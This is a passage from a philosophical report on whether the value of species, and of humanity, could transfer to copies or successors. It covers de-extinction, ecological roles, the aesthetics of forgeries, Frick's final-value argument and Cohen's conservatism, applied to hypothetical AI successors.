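### Revived species as a test of transfer

De-extinction, the attempt to bring back an extinct species through breeding, cloning or genetic engineering, is more ambitious than using the Aldabra tortoises, which were never meant to be Mauritian tortoises. It is the closest thing to a real test of whether a species' value can transfer to something people have made.

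In 2016, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main international list of threatened species, published guidelines on creating proxies of extinct species. A proxy is a substitute that represents the extinct form in some sense, such as its appearance, behaviour or ecology. The IUCN chose the word partly to avoid suggesting an exact copy. It held that the legitimate aim of making a proxy is to produce a functional equivalent that can restore lost ecological processes. By that standard, a proxy succeeds if it fills the role, whether or not it belongs to the old species.

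In April 2025, the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had recovered dire wolf DNA from a tooth and a skull, made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and cloned the cells. Dogs gave birth to the three resulting pups. By the company's estimate, dire wolves and grey wolves share about 99.5 per cent of their DNA, which leaves about 12 million differences in a genome of roughly 2.4 billion letters.

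The IUCN's specialist group on wolves and other canids concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, at first defended the name by arguing that biologists can classify animals by their appearance, but she later described the pups as grey wolves with 20 edits. The pups are not descended from dire wolves, and they do not fill the same ecological role, because they live in a fenced preserve and keepers feed them. Even if Colossal released them, much of the large prey that dire wolves hunted is extinct. The pups may share some of the dire wolf's appearance, but nobody alive has seen a dire wolf to compare them with.

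It is harder to say what a better revival of an extinct species would achieve. The philosophers Helena Siipi and Leonard Finkelman set out four interpretations in *The Extinction and De-Extinction of Species* (2017).

| Interpretation | Do the new animals belong to the old species? | Is the old species still extinct? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | No, they are copies of its members | Yes |
| Re-creation | Yes | Yes |
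| Non-extinction | Yes | No, and it never really was |
| Literal resurrection | Yes | No, but it was for a time |

Which interpretation to choose depends on what a species is. If certain traits define a species, then a new animal with those traits belongs to it. If a species is a historical individual, as Hull thought, then replication is the natural interpretation because the species' history was broken. Any value in the old lineage is then permanently lost, and the copies can at most compensate for it. The other three interpretations leave more room for the value to transfer but do not guarantee it. For example, a perfect mammoth in a zoo might belong to the old species but do none of what mammoths did on the steppe.

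In *The Ethics of Reviving Long Extinct Species* (2013), Sandler considered whether revival would do justice to the species, recover lost value, create new value or help conservation. He found that the good reasons for revival concern scientific and technological achievement, and that people have no obligation to attempt it. On that view, a revived mammoth would be valuable in somewhat the way a Moon landing is. That value is real, but the original mammoths did not have it, so it would compensate for the loss without undoing it.

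In *The Ethics of De-Extinction* (2014), Shlomo Cohen discusses the argument that people owe revival to the species they destroyed. The argument works only if the revived species is the one that people wronged. If the new animals are only copies, creating them is like compensating a victim's lookalike. In *Should Extinction Be Forever?* (2016), Karim Jebari argues that if we have reasons to preserve species for their own sake, we may also have reasons to re-create those we have lost. His argument challenges anyone who would spend a fortune to save the last rhinoceroses but nothing to bring them back a century later. One answer is that the rhinoceroses' unbroken history matters. Someone who values rhinoceroses only for their grazing cannot give that answer. They should care about the century without grazing, but not about where the later grazers came from.

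### What the rest of nature would lose without people

Humanity's ecological role is difficult to identify. On Morrow's account, a role stays fairly constant as conditions change, but people clear forest in one place and plant it in another. Particular human populations have clearer roles. In the deserts of Western Australia, Martu people burn small patches of grassland while hunting monitor lizards. Rebecca Bliege Bird and colleagues found in 2013 that the lizards were more common where the Martu hunted most, because the burning creates a patchwork of old and new growth. In places like this, removing people would damage the community that Leopold wanted to protect.

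These cases are exceptions in a larger record of damage. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the philosopher Paul Taylor argued that every living thing has a good of its own and that humans are not superior to the rest. He observed that people depend on other living things, while most wild plants and animals would do as well or better without people. He thought that anyone voicing the true interest of the community of life would most likely greet the end of humanity with a hearty "Good riddance!" In his 1980 essay, Callicott suggested that the human population should perhaps be about twice that of bears, allowing for differences in size. He later softened his view, holding that duties to nature add to older duties to other people and do not replace them.

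Ecocentrists, who hold that ecosystems have final value, often reply that humans belong to ecosystems too. Owe and colleagues report that ecocentrists aim to reconcile human culture with ecological reality so that all can flourish. That is a sensible account of how people ought to live, but it doesn't show that ecosystems would be worse off without people who did not live that way. If a species' value depends on what it does for the biotic community, humanity's value may well be negative.

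The philosopher Todd May reaches a similar conclusion in Gulf News' *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, though he gives more weight to harm to conscious animals than to ecosystems. People are changing the climate, taking over habitats and breeding vast numbers of animals for miserable lives on factory farms, and he sees no sign that they will stop. He also thinks human extinction would be a tragedy, because it would end art, science and a kind of wonder at the world. But he thinks that sacrificing even one innocent person to save Shakespeare's works would be too much, and that animal suffering outweighs everything humans have created unless animals matter vastly less than people. He therefore tentatively suggests that human extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. He applies this to future people, who would never exist to lose anything, and leaves open what it implies for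 people alive now.

The Shakespeare example supports less than May wants. Most people would refuse to kill someone for the plays because killing an innocent person is wrong, whatever the plays are worth. In his other example, a bomb threatens the Louvre, and rescuers would save several people before the paintings without having to kill anyone. This avoids the problem, but losing one museum is a much smaller loss than losing all art and everyone who could make more.

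May's conclusion also depends on a forecast about farming, which people could change without dying out. He may underestimate suffering in the wild, too. He admits that nature is violent, but if most wild animals live short lives of hunger and fear, an Earth without people could contain more suffering, because wild animals would spread across former farmland. An ecocentrist might welcome that spread, though someone who counts only animal suffering might not.

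People may still have one role that no other species can fill. An asteroid could cause another mass extinction, and in about a billion years a brighter Sun will probably make Earth too hot for most life. Only a species with advanced technology could do anything about either. Owe and colleagues describe Bruce Tonn's argument that humanity is obliged to keep life from Earth going indefinitely, including by eventually carrying it into space. If Tonn is right, people are valuable to the rest of life because they might be able to save it. But this value is instrumental, and AI that could deflect an asteroid would be just as valuable in that role.

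### Whether an AI population could have an ecological role

Machines can already do some of the work of living things in ecosystems. In *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots*, van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017) use the name "ecobots" for robots that play an ecological role, such as proxy predator, or that improve how an ecosystem works. One early example is COTSbot, an underwater robot that researchers in Queensland built to find coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish and kill them by injection. If controlling starfish is a role, and Morrow allows parts of an ecosystem other than species to have roles, then her account does not rule out a robot having that role.

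Potts, Neumann and colleagues (2018) objected to a similar plan, robot bees for pollinating crops, after Walmart applied for a patent on them. Some of their six objections concerned cost and performance, which better engineering could overcome. They also argued that robot pollination would damage wider ecosystems and erode the value people place on biodiversity. Robots would not feed the birds that eat bees, for example. Engineers who replace a species reproduce the parts of its role that they know about and care about, as did the conservationists who chose a tortoise to spread ebony seeds.

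Unlike a robot bee, the members of an AI successor might be minds running in data centres, with no part in any food web. They would still use land, water and electricity, and affect ecosystems roughly as a city does. Owe and colleagues suggest that computer-based life could have an "ecosystem" of its own, made of software, hardware and energy. If natural ecosystems are valuable for their webs of relationships and their creativity, an artificial one might be valuable for the same reasons, and AI could then have roles within it. These would be new roles in a new system, so any value they had would compensate for the lost value of humanity's roles rather than continue it.

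If successors are judged by their effect on the rest of life, the machine population of scenario (c) might do better than humanity. It would have no need to farm animals, and it could continue burning the Martu's grassland and tending the ebony on Mauritius. It would also keep much of the art and science whose loss May regards as the tragic part of human extinction. The AI of scenario (d) might instead cover the continents with solar panels and do far worse. The grazing descendants of scenario (a) could do best, because they would spread seeds and build no factories. Ranking successors by their ecological role doesn't capture what most people mean when they say that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake.

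Bradley's appeal to variety is more favorable to humanity, since it counts people as one more kind of thing in the world whether or not they are good for the others. But it gives them no special importance. *Homo sapiens* has close living relatives in the chimpanzees, so its extinction might reduce the variety of life less than the loss of the platypus, which has hardly any close relatives. Thinking machines would be a more novel addition than another primate, and they might more than make up for the variety lost with humans. Yet they would exist before the last human died, so the world's variety would already include them, and if all else stayed the same, that death would leave the world with one kind fewer.

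## Aesthetic value and the problem of copies

Congress listed "esthetic" value first among its reasons for protecting species, and many people would do the same. They want tigers to survive because tigers are magnificent, whatever they think about lineages, ecosystems or biodiversity. If that is why a species is worth keeping, it matters whether a perfect copy of a beautiful thing is as good as the original.

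### Russow's test cases

In "Why Do Species Matter?" (1981), the philosopher Lilly-Marlene Russow tested the usual explanations of why species matter against eight cases, most of them real. Kazez (2021), in teaching notes on the essay, says the cases are meant to show that concern for species is uneven and complicated. The table's readings of the cases mostly follow the lecture slides *Valuing Species*.

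| Case | Situation | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Snail darter | A dam threatens a small fish known from one stretch of river | Economic needs may outweigh a species' value |
| Père David's deer | The deer survives only in captivity, and nobody is sure what its natural habitat was | A species may matter without an ecological role |
| Red wolf | Red wolves breed with coyotes until few "pure" wolves remain | It can be unclear what saving a species means |
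| Baltimore and Bullock's orioles | Ornithologists merge two species into one because the birds interbreed | The number of species is not what matters |
| Appaloosa horse | A spotted breed almost disappears after the US Army defeats the Nez Percé people, and breeders revive it | People can want to save something that is not a species |
| Laboratory rats | Researchers let special strains die out after finishing their experiments | Variety alone is not what matters |
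| Malarial mosquitoes | Health workers try to wipe out the kinds that carry disease | Human health may outweigh a species' value |
| Zebra | Breeders save zebras from hunters by breeding out their stripes | Saving the species may not save what people value |

Ornithologists separated the two orioles again in 1995. As with the Mexican duck, it is hard to believe that changing the classification created or destroyed any value. The snail darter may be a similar case. Legal Planet's *What is a species* (2025) discusses research that casts doubt on whether it is a distinct species, though the law could still protect it as a subspecies or a distinct population.

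The zebra case is the most telling because zebras without stripes would have the same ancestors and eat the same grass, so neither lineage nor ecological role explains the loss. Russow explains it by arguing that people value the beauty of individual animals. They admire the grace of the tigers they see rather than that of the species *Panthera tigris*. She thinks members of rare species seem especially valuable because people have fewer chances to see them.

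Her account gives little reason to protect plain species. *Endangered Species and Intrinsic Value*, a review of a book by Ian Smith, discusses an endangered chub, a river fish that is unimpressive at best and has no obvious use. Some species seem plain only because people haven't looked closely. Derek Turner, in the Blog of the APA's *Nature's Beauty is Historical* (2023), notes that insects excite few people until a photographer shows them a bee up close. But this doesn't resolve Alastair Gunn's worry in *Why should we care about rare species?* (1980) that a case based on human concern protects only the species that enough people happen to care about.

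Philosophers also disagree about how much weight beauty should have. Hettinger (2010), in *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation*, defends it as an important value and a legitimate reason to treat some animals differently from others. Gary Varner, whom Hettinger quotes elsewhere, thinks natural beauty is at best a tiebreaker. In his example, a ban on logging old forests would be hard to justify by their beauty alone if it put thousands of people out of work. However much beauty matters for animals, nobody should think that a plain person matters less than a handsome one. Beauty therefore can't explain why individual people matter, though it might be a further reason to be glad that humanity exists.

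*Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (Odenbaugh and Tenen, Blog of the APA, 2023) raises two objections to Russow. The first is that the number of chances to see an endangered animal can't explain its special value. A hiker might be just as likely to see a wolverine, which is elusive but not endangered, and the endangered animal would still seem to have a special value. The second is that a species can itself be beautiful, as a piece of music can be beautiful in a way its separate notes are not. Nobody can see a whole species at once, but that doesn't rule out its beauty, since people find the moon beautiful without seeing all of it at once.

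The wolverine example defeats Russow's explanation of rarity, but the comparison with the moon is less convincing. A person looking at half the moon sees a large part of it, while a person looking at one tiger has to know a lot about tigers to appreciate it as part of a species. Beauty of this sort therefore depends on knowledge as well as appearance. Odenbaugh and Tenen accept that appreciating a tiger in this way takes a special kind of attention.

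### Species as works of art

The philosopher Elliott Sober compared species with works of art in "Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism" (1986). He first rejected several familiar arguments, including that any species might turn out to be useful and that every extinction brings disaster closer (Oxford University Press, *Chapter 43 Summary*). He instead proposed basing environmentalism on aesthetic value and keeping traditional ethical theories (Attfield 2011, *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*). On this view, people can object to an extinction as they would to the destruction of a great painting, without believing that a species has interests or feels pain.

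The comparison also explains two attitudes that are puzzling if we consider only animal welfare. Context matters in both art and nature. An altarpiece loses some of its value in a storeroom far from its church, and a leopard loses some of its value in a zoo, even if it is perfectly comfortable there. Rarity seems to matter in both as well. Losing one of an artist's three surviving paintings is worse than losing one of three hundred, and conservationists feel much the same about animals, although a rare animal suffers no more than a common one.

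Attfield doubts that aesthetic value lets Sober avoid holist theories such as Callicott's. This doubt has some merit, because if a leopard is more beautiful in its forest, people are partly admiring the forest. Another difficulty is that artists make works of art for a purpose, whereas nobody made the leopard. Thompson (1995), in *Aesthetics and the Value of Nature*, replies to difficulties with appeals to natural beauty by arguing that appreciating great art is more like appreciating wild places than many people have supposed.

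### Whether rarity adds value

*Rarity and Endangerment* discusses the value of rarity using the example of Tukul, an imaginary Javan rhino in a zoo. A visitor, Maria, finds him wonderful. When the keeper tells her that Tukul is one of the last of his kind, she finds him precious. The paper examines where this extra value comes from, assuming it is real.

Callicott wrote in his 1980 essay that the preciousness of an individual deer is inversely proportional to the population of its species. Taken literally, this gives the species a fixed value and divides it among the members. If each of 1,000 deer is worth one unit, then each of 500 deer is worth two, and the total is 1,000 units either way. This has the strange result that poachers could kill all but one of the deer without reducing the total value, but would destroy all of it by killing the last one. Tenen has made a more modest proposal,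 that rarity amplifies the value of things that are already good, so a dangerous parasite would not gain value by becoming rare.

*Rarity and Endangerment* doubts that rarity amplifies final value even for good things. Rarity may only draw attention to value the animal already had. The animal's instrumental value does change. When few rhinos are left, any fertile one has what the paper calls "progenitive value", because it may help to save the species. Suppose that only Tukul and two females remain, and both females die. Tukul is rarer than ever, but he has lost nearly all of his progenitive value because he can no longer breed. He has also gained "persistence value", because the species will last only as long as he does. Once these values are distinguished from rarity, it is hard to find anything left for rarity itself to explain.

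The paper's last suggestion applies to people. Alfred, an old man, keeps his mother's ring and a lucky pebble from a childhood holiday. When he dies, the world as he experienced it disappears, and with it the meaning these things had for him. If his wife survives him, part of that world survives in hers. But if Alfred was the last member of his people, nobody is left who understands his language or hears a nightjar's call as a sign of bad luck. His death is a greater loss because so little of his world overlaps with anyone else's.

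On this view, how much value would be lost when the last human died depends partly on who came afterwards. Uploads would share most of the human world at first. The cultural heirs in scenario (c) would know what a mother's ring means to people, and might come to care about such things themselves. The AI in scenario (d) might know the same facts, but it could know that a people thought a nightjar's call unlucky without feeling uneasy when it heard one.

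### Elliot's "Faking Nature"

Suppose a company wants to mine coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to restore them exactly afterwards. Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), calls the idea behind such promises the "restoration thesis", which says that creating something of equal value later compensates for destroying something valuable now. He thinks the new dunes would be worth less even if nobody could tell the difference, because part of the value of a natural area is that people did not make it. He compares this to art, where many people think a forgery lacks a value that the original has.

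He supports this with three examples. A council engineer who needs to lay sewer pipes offers to replace a fragile garden sculpture with a perfect replica, but the owner does not accept this as full compensation. Someone who expects a Vermeer for a birthday receives an exact replica of a lost one and is disappointed to learn what it is. Someone who treasures a delicate carving no longer values it in the same way after learning that it is made from the bone of a person killed for the purpose. The carving is the weakest example. It shows that an object's origins can affect how people feel about it, but horror at a murder is a poor guide to what is wrong with a harmless copy.

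Elliot then describes John, who loves wilderness. A technologist connects John to an experience machine that gives him the sensation of hiking through a wild landscape. In a second version, John is taken blindfolded to a forest of plastic trees. In a third, he walks through a real forest, with its native trees and animals, that people have restored after strip mining. Each time, John believes he is in untouched wilderness. Elliot says John gets less than he wants in all three cases, though he gets far more in the restored forest than among the plastic trees.

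Elliot's conclusion is more limited than the word "fake" suggests. He accepts that a restored forest has value, that replanting barren land can be good, and that other considerations might justify the mine. In this report's terms, he denies that the value of a natural origin can transfer, but leaves open whether something else could compensate for it. He also doesn't think that responses to nature are strictly aesthetic. He uses the comparison with art to show that people can reasonably care where a thing came from.

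### Replies to the forgery analogy

The blog essay *Robert Elliot* (2016) adopts the philosopher Richard Sylvan's reply that a forger has to deceive people but a restorer does not, and concludes that a restored landscape is more like an honest copy than a forgery. Its author thinks most exact copies are as valuable as their originals, and that a few may be more valuable, such as the first painting a robot ever copied. That copy's extra value would come from its history, so the example supports Elliot's main point that history affects value, but weakens his assumption that the original is always more valuable.

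Light, in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, argues that some projects to restore nature resemble the repair of a painting. If a road accident damages the middle panel of a three-panel work and a conservator repairs it, the museum still has the same painting. Light distinguishes restoration that makes up for past harm from restoration that excuses new harm. But he also accepts Mark Sagoff's argument about Michelangelo's *Pietà*, which the Vatican repaired with newly made pieces after an attack in 1972. Sagoff thought the new material made it a combined work, no longer purely Michelangelo's. Cleaning a statue or reattaching its own fragments does not raise that problem. Light's reply therefore works best where much of the original remains, but a successor to an extinct humanity would be a replacement rather than a repair.

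A more sceptical reply is that a false belief about origin explains the whole reaction. The person with the replica Vermeer expected a Vermeer, and John thinks he is in untouched forest. Perhaps they are disappointed only because they found out they were wrong. If someone had told John about the strip mine before he set out, he might have enjoyed his walk and felt nothing was missing.

The sculpture is a counterexample to the claim that false belief explains every such reaction. The engineer tells the owner in advance that the new piece will be a replica, so the owner has no false belief, but still does not regard the exchange as even. This does not show that the owner is right to care about origin. The owner might instead be attached to one particular object, and G. A. Cohen's conservatism about value defends such attachments on other grounds.

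Elliot also argues that a thief who secretly swapped a real Vermeer for a perfect replica would cause a loss even if the owner never noticed. A sceptic will answer that only the resale price has been lost. The example cannot settle this disagreement, because whether anything else has been lost is the point in dispute. It does clarify Elliot's view that what matters is the object's actual origin, and that a successful lie about its origin is no substitute.

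### Appearance or history

If aesthetic value lies in how a thing looks, sounds and moves, a perfect copy has all of it. A convincing engineered mammoth would be as good to look at as the extinct ones. If it depends instead on knowing a thing's history, no copy has the value of the original, because a copy has a different history. Someone who mistakes the copy for the original has the right feelings but doesn't know the copy's actual history.

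Turner argues that a thing's history affects its aesthetic value. He says that a salad made with tomatoes from a friend's garden is aesthetically better than one made with shop tomatoes, even if a stranger could hardly taste the difference. He also says that readers would judge his essay's qualities differently if they learned that ChatGPT had written it, and that a species that evolved over ages differs aesthetically from one just like it that a god created recently. His best example is the Franklin tree, which had disappeared from its small range in Georgia by the early nineteenth century. As far as anyone knows, every living Franklin tree descends from seeds that the botanist William Bartram collected. Turner must have walked past one many times without noticing it until a colleague told him the story.

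One could call this beauty, and Hettinger uses "beauty" broadly enough to include the "ancient character" of an object. But Turner's walks also show the limits of the historical view. The tree had the same history on the days he ignored it, so the history had no effect on him until he learned it. The Open University's *Exploring philosophy* (2018) adds that knowing an object's history can change how the object looks. If so, appearance and history are not sharply distinct, although a convincing lie about the object's history could presumably change how it looks in the same way.

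Aesthetic value probably depends on both a thing's appearance and its history, in proportions that vary from case to case, and a copy keeps only the appearance. A child who has never heard of evolution can be overwhelmed by a tiger, and it would be odd to say that the child has missed its aesthetic value. But if only appearance mattered, a plastic forest that looked, smelled and sounded right would be as good as a real one.

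### Humanity as something to appreciate

People are among the things that people most enjoy looking at. If the beauty of human bodies lies in their appearance, lifelike androids could have all of it, including a dancer's walk and the expression on a face, without thinking or feeling anything. The AI of scenario (d) could then displace humanity and still preserve this value in full by keeping such androids on display. On the historical view, the androids have none of this value, because no human being was ever born with their faces.

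Ways of life are harder to copy, but the same choice applies. Machines could hold a village festival every year with the right songs, food and quarrels. If they had learned it from people and cared about it, they would be continuing the custom, as villagers do today when they learn it from their grandparents. Otherwise, their festival might be like the exact replica of a Scottish lochside castle that Elliot imagines in some future Disneyland. The cultural heirs of scenario (c) could be pupils who say openly whom they learned from, unlike forgers, who hide where their work comes from. The historical view therefore leaves room for them to carry on some of the value of human ways of life.

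Many human works would outlast humanity. Vermeer's paintings would keep both their appearance and their history for as long as someone looked after them. A novel is safer still, since any accurate copy of the text preserves it. But people would no longer make new works. If a work's value depends on how it looks or sounds, new symphonies by AI could be as valuable as new symphonies by people. If its history matters, AI symphonies would have a different kind of value, as the first robot-made copy might, and that value could compensate for the missing human music.

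### Whether anyone needs to be looking

In 1903, Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one exist. Later in the same book, he wrote that beauty by itself has very little value compared with someone's awareness of it. Owe and colleagues list Rolston among those who think that nature has aesthetic quality independently of any observer.

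If beauty needs no observer, paintings would keep their value after human extinction for as long as they survived. If it does need one, their value depends on someone being there to appreciate them. Other animals might help a little, since Owe and colleagues cite research that finds an aesthetic sense in a range of species, but they could not follow a novel. AI successors could if they had experiences. A program that only sorted pictures into beautiful and ugly would not be enough, because it would not appreciate them. On the historical view, successors with experiences might be better observers than people, since they could know the history of every painting in a museum, but they might also not care for any of the art.

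AI could also be an object of appreciation. Owe and colleagues note that writers have already found aesthetic quality in robots and AI. A civilisation of machines might be beautiful to look at or have beautiful ideas. If its members admired one another, they would be both observers and objects, creating new aesthetic value that need not involve anything human. If they admired Vermeer's paintings, they would be preserving existing value. They could preserve the value of living people as objects of appreciation only to the extent that androids and recordings can.

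There is also something wrong with treating aesthetic value as the main thing humanity has to lose. A visitor who loved people only as most people love tigers could be content with a few hundred humans in a well-run park. Sober's point about context would give the visitor a reason to house them in a real town, and Russow's would give the visitor a reason to select people for their looks.

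## The argument that humanity has final value

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake because of what human beings can think, feel and do, and that this value gives people now a moral reason to keep humanity going. This is a better account than one on which keeping a few hundred people in a well-run park would be enough, since that would leave out most of what makes humanity worth keeping.

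### Frick's argument

Frick compares two explanations of why humanity's long-term survival matters. The more familiar one is that survival would allow more happy people to live. Frick looks for an alternative, partly because he takes seriously the intuition of neutrality, the thought that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. His alternative has four steps:

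1. Some things besides individual people and animals have final value, and species are among them.
2. Humanity has final value too.
3. Anyone who recognises a thing's final value has reason to care whether it continues and, where possible, to help it continue.
4. People therefore have reason to ensure that humanity survives, whether or not this benefits the people who would be born.

The claim about species comes from environmental ethics, and Frick cites Rolston and Bradley. Rolston places the value in a species' line of descent, while Bradley places it in what the species adds to a varied world. Frick needs more than Bradley offers, because he wants to show that humanity itself has the value.

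Frick asks the reader to grant that humanity has final value and doesn't try to prove it. The comparison with other species makes the request reasonable, since someone who would mourn the last white rhinoceros for the species' sake needs a reason to deny humanity the same concern. Rolston argues in the opposite direction, from the premise that *Homo sapiens* ought to exist to the conclusion that other species should too. A reader who accepts either starting point can reach the other, but neither philosopher does much to persuade a reader who doubts that any species has final value.

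The step from humanity's having value to there being reason for it to survive draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that it would be strange to value something and see no reason of any kind to preserve it. That is plausible for languages, friendships and forests, but less so for a firework display, which would be worse if it never ended. So the right response to a valuable thing depends on what kind of thing it is. Humanity seems closer to a language than to a firework display, since people leave projects unfinished and expect others to take them up, but this is a separate judgement about humanity that doesn't follow from its having value.

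Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that most people want humanity to continue into the future but do not want to maximise the number of people alive at any one time. This would be puzzling if the reason for survival were the number of happy lives, but the argument explains it if people value humanity roughly as they value a species. Someone who loves rhinoceroses wants them to survive without wanting as many of them as possible.

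### A species valued for its capacities

Frick models humanity's final value on that of a species, but the features he names are capacities, such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the ability to make and appreciate art and science, and a sense of history. A beggar's-tick has none of these, so if Rolston is right about it, a species can have final value without them. And if humanity has final value because of these capacities, its being a species may not matter much.

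Human lineage and the capacities on Frick's list could exist separately. The grazing descendants in scenario (a) would continue the human lineage but have none of the capacities, while the humanoids of Arcturus V would have all of them but no human ancestors. If the capacities ground humanity's value, the Arcturans have that value and the grazers have lost it.

AI successors would be in much the same position as the Arcturans. AI already uses complex language and reasons about difficult problems. Whether it could appreciate music or feel the force of a moral reason depends partly on whether it has experiences, which the case of the painless extinction assumes. On that assumption, nothing on Frick's list seems to require a human body or human parents. (A sense of history might require a history to have a sense of, but the successors could learn ours.)

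In his summary of Frick's view, Mogensen calls these capacities "unique". This is more naturally read as a description of how things have stood so far than as the reason humanity is valuable. If humanity were valuable because nothing else had these capacities, that would block the transfer to AI successors, but humanity would also lose value on the day the first machine acquired them, even with every human being still alive and unchanged. That seems implausible, since a person's wit isn't worth less when others are witty too.

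Others have proposed that the value lies in what people do with their capacities. Owen Clifton, in a paper whose abstract is published by Queen's University, asks whether the value of rational activity explains why human extinction would be bad. He wants to explain why losing a utopian future would matter terribly and losing a dystopian one would not, even if the dystopia contained more total happiness. If rational activity were the whole answer, humanity would matter as the place where that activity happens, and machines that reasoned well could continue what was valuable about humanity without being human.

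A defender of Frick could reply that the human species is what has final value, and that it has this value because of its capacities. Similarly, a painting may be valuable because of its beauty, but the painting is still the thing that has the value. This reply is coherent and probably the best way to read Frick, but it leaves open why something else with the same capacities should count for less.

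### The white rhinoceros

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity dies out. He uses the example of white rhinoceroses. It may be good that the world contains them, but every species dies out eventually, and the world's history will have contained white rhinoceroses whether the last one dies next year or in a million years. If the good thing is that such animals exist at some time, it is hard to see what further generations add. Lenman still thinks people can reasonably want successors, but for personal reasons, such as wanting someone to remember them and their work.

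Frick replies that this misdescribes what people value when they value a species. They value "the ongoing instantiation of the universal". A universal is a property or kind that many things can share, and the things that have it are its instances. Each white rhinoceros is an instance of the kind *white rhinoceros*, and people who value the kind want it to keep having instances. They are not attached to particular rhinoceroses, which will die in any case, and it doesn't satisfy them that some existed in the past.

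That is a fair account of how conservationists feel, since the dodo's long existence does not console them for its extinction. But Lenman could accept the description and still ask what justifies the feeling, and Frick would have to return to his claim that valuing a thing properly includes wanting it to continue. Some values even seem to favour a shorter history. Mogensen discusses the ideal of Achilles, who preferred a brief, glorious life to a long and comfortable one. If the average level of human achievement is what matters, a long and contented decline could make humanity's history worse.

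Frick treats humanity as a universal, which matters for successors because a universal can have new instances after all its earlier ones are gone. If all gold were destroyed, for example, new gold could still form. Frick thereby moves away from Hull's view that a species is a historical individual, like France. On that view, a species has no instances, and a lineage that has ended can't return.

He need not give up lineage entirely, because descent can be part of a universal. Being a grandchild of Queen Victoria, for example, is a property that many people share but that requires particular ancestors. Only human descendants can instantiate the universal *being descended from the first humans*, but an AI could instantiate *having the capacities on Frick's list* as well as a person could. The phrase fits both universals, but Frick's reasons for thinking humanity valuable support the one about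 capacities, since nothing on his list concerns ancestry.

The capacities version also has an awkward result. Suppose astronomers learn that the Arcturans exist. The universal would then still have instances if humanity died out, so human extinction would no longer interrupt what Frick says matters. Most people would not feel much relieved by the news. Perhaps they care about the universal being instantiated *here*, by beings who follow on from us, or perhaps they value humanity as a particular thing. Frick's own case of generations with no connection to one another bears on whether continuity with us matters.

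### Cohen's conservatism

Frick also draws on G. A. Cohen's defense of a kind of conservatism. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) describes it as a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something of greater value could replace it. One source of the bias is *particular valuing*, which means valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is and not only for the amount of value in it. Another is *personal valuing*, which means valuing a thing for its relation to oneself. Cohen also thinks people must accept some things as given and not try to control or reshape everything.

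Cohen contrasts cherishing a thing with keeping it only "until something better comes along". A person who keeps a sculpture on those terms values only the beauty it contains and would exchange it for something slightly more beautiful. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2013) illustrates the difference with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could make an *Eve* that everyone agreed would be more beautiful, but only by destroying the *David* and reusing the rare material it was made of. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would tell him to do it, whereas Cohen would keep the *David*.

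The bias has limits. Cohen thinks that a large enough gain can justify a replacement, though people should still regret what they lose, and that justice always outweighs the bias. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that collects Cohen's essay, puts the rule in a formula. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) the additional weight that the existing thing has as a particular, one should replace it only if

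*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose humanity is worth 100 and has an additional weight of 30 against replacement. A machine civilisation worth 120 would be better than humanity, but people would have reason not to let it replace humanity. One worth 140 would justify the replacement, but with regret. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure either quantity, but the example shows how Cohen's view differs from a denial that value can transfer. On Cohen's view, even if the machines had everything that makes humanity valuable, and more of it, there would still be a reason to keep humanity.

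Bader raises a problem for this accounting. Once the machines exist, they are particular valuable things too. If their additional value is 36, they count for 156 in all, against humanity's 130. A conservative who opposed the replacement beforehand should then be glad of it afterwards. Bader thinks it would be better to drop the additional value and say that existing things have a status that people ought to respect. On that version, the machines' later worth does not change what people owed to humanity while it existed.

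Cohen's concern extends to valuable things that will exist in the future as well as those that exist now. Bader also infers from this that if something with as much particular value will replace a thing whatever anyone does, the loss gives no cause for regret on Cohen's grounds. If the last humans were going to die childless and machines were certain to come after them, Cohen's view would give little reason to object to the machines. It is strongest as an objection when people can still choose between continuing humanity and replacing it.

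Philosophers disagree about what justifies the bias. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes "existential", "attitudinal" and "object-affecting" answers, and prefers the last. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) offers a more modest account, on which a thing's own properties, or the value that depends on them, warrant keeping it. Applied to humanity, this would mean that people deserve to survive because of what they are like, and that having existed first adds nothing to their claim. Machines with the same properties would also deserve to survive once they existed, but their arrival wouldn't cancel humanity's claim.

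The mere fact that something exists may also matter less than Cohen's examples suggest. Pugh and colleagues change the story so that Michelangelo makes the *Eve* from leftover material and immediately thinks of a better sculpture, which he could make only by destroying the *Eve*. Replacing the *Eve* seems much less bad than replacing the *David*, although both exist. They conclude that replacing the *David* seems bad mostly because of its long history with its admirers. *Conservatism Reconsidered* likewise argues that our judgements about Cohen's own cases do not favour his thesis over ordinary theories of value, although it constructs another case, Mirrored Histories, that does. If replacing humanity would also be bad mostly because of its history, then Cohen's argument depends on something that Frick's list of capacities leaves out.

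### Enhancement and replacement

Cohen applied his view to human beings only briefly. He imagined a man who steadily replaces the defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called the scene "ghastly". He also asked whether genetic engineers should remove envy if they could. He said he would not want to eliminate all our bad features, partly because they are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

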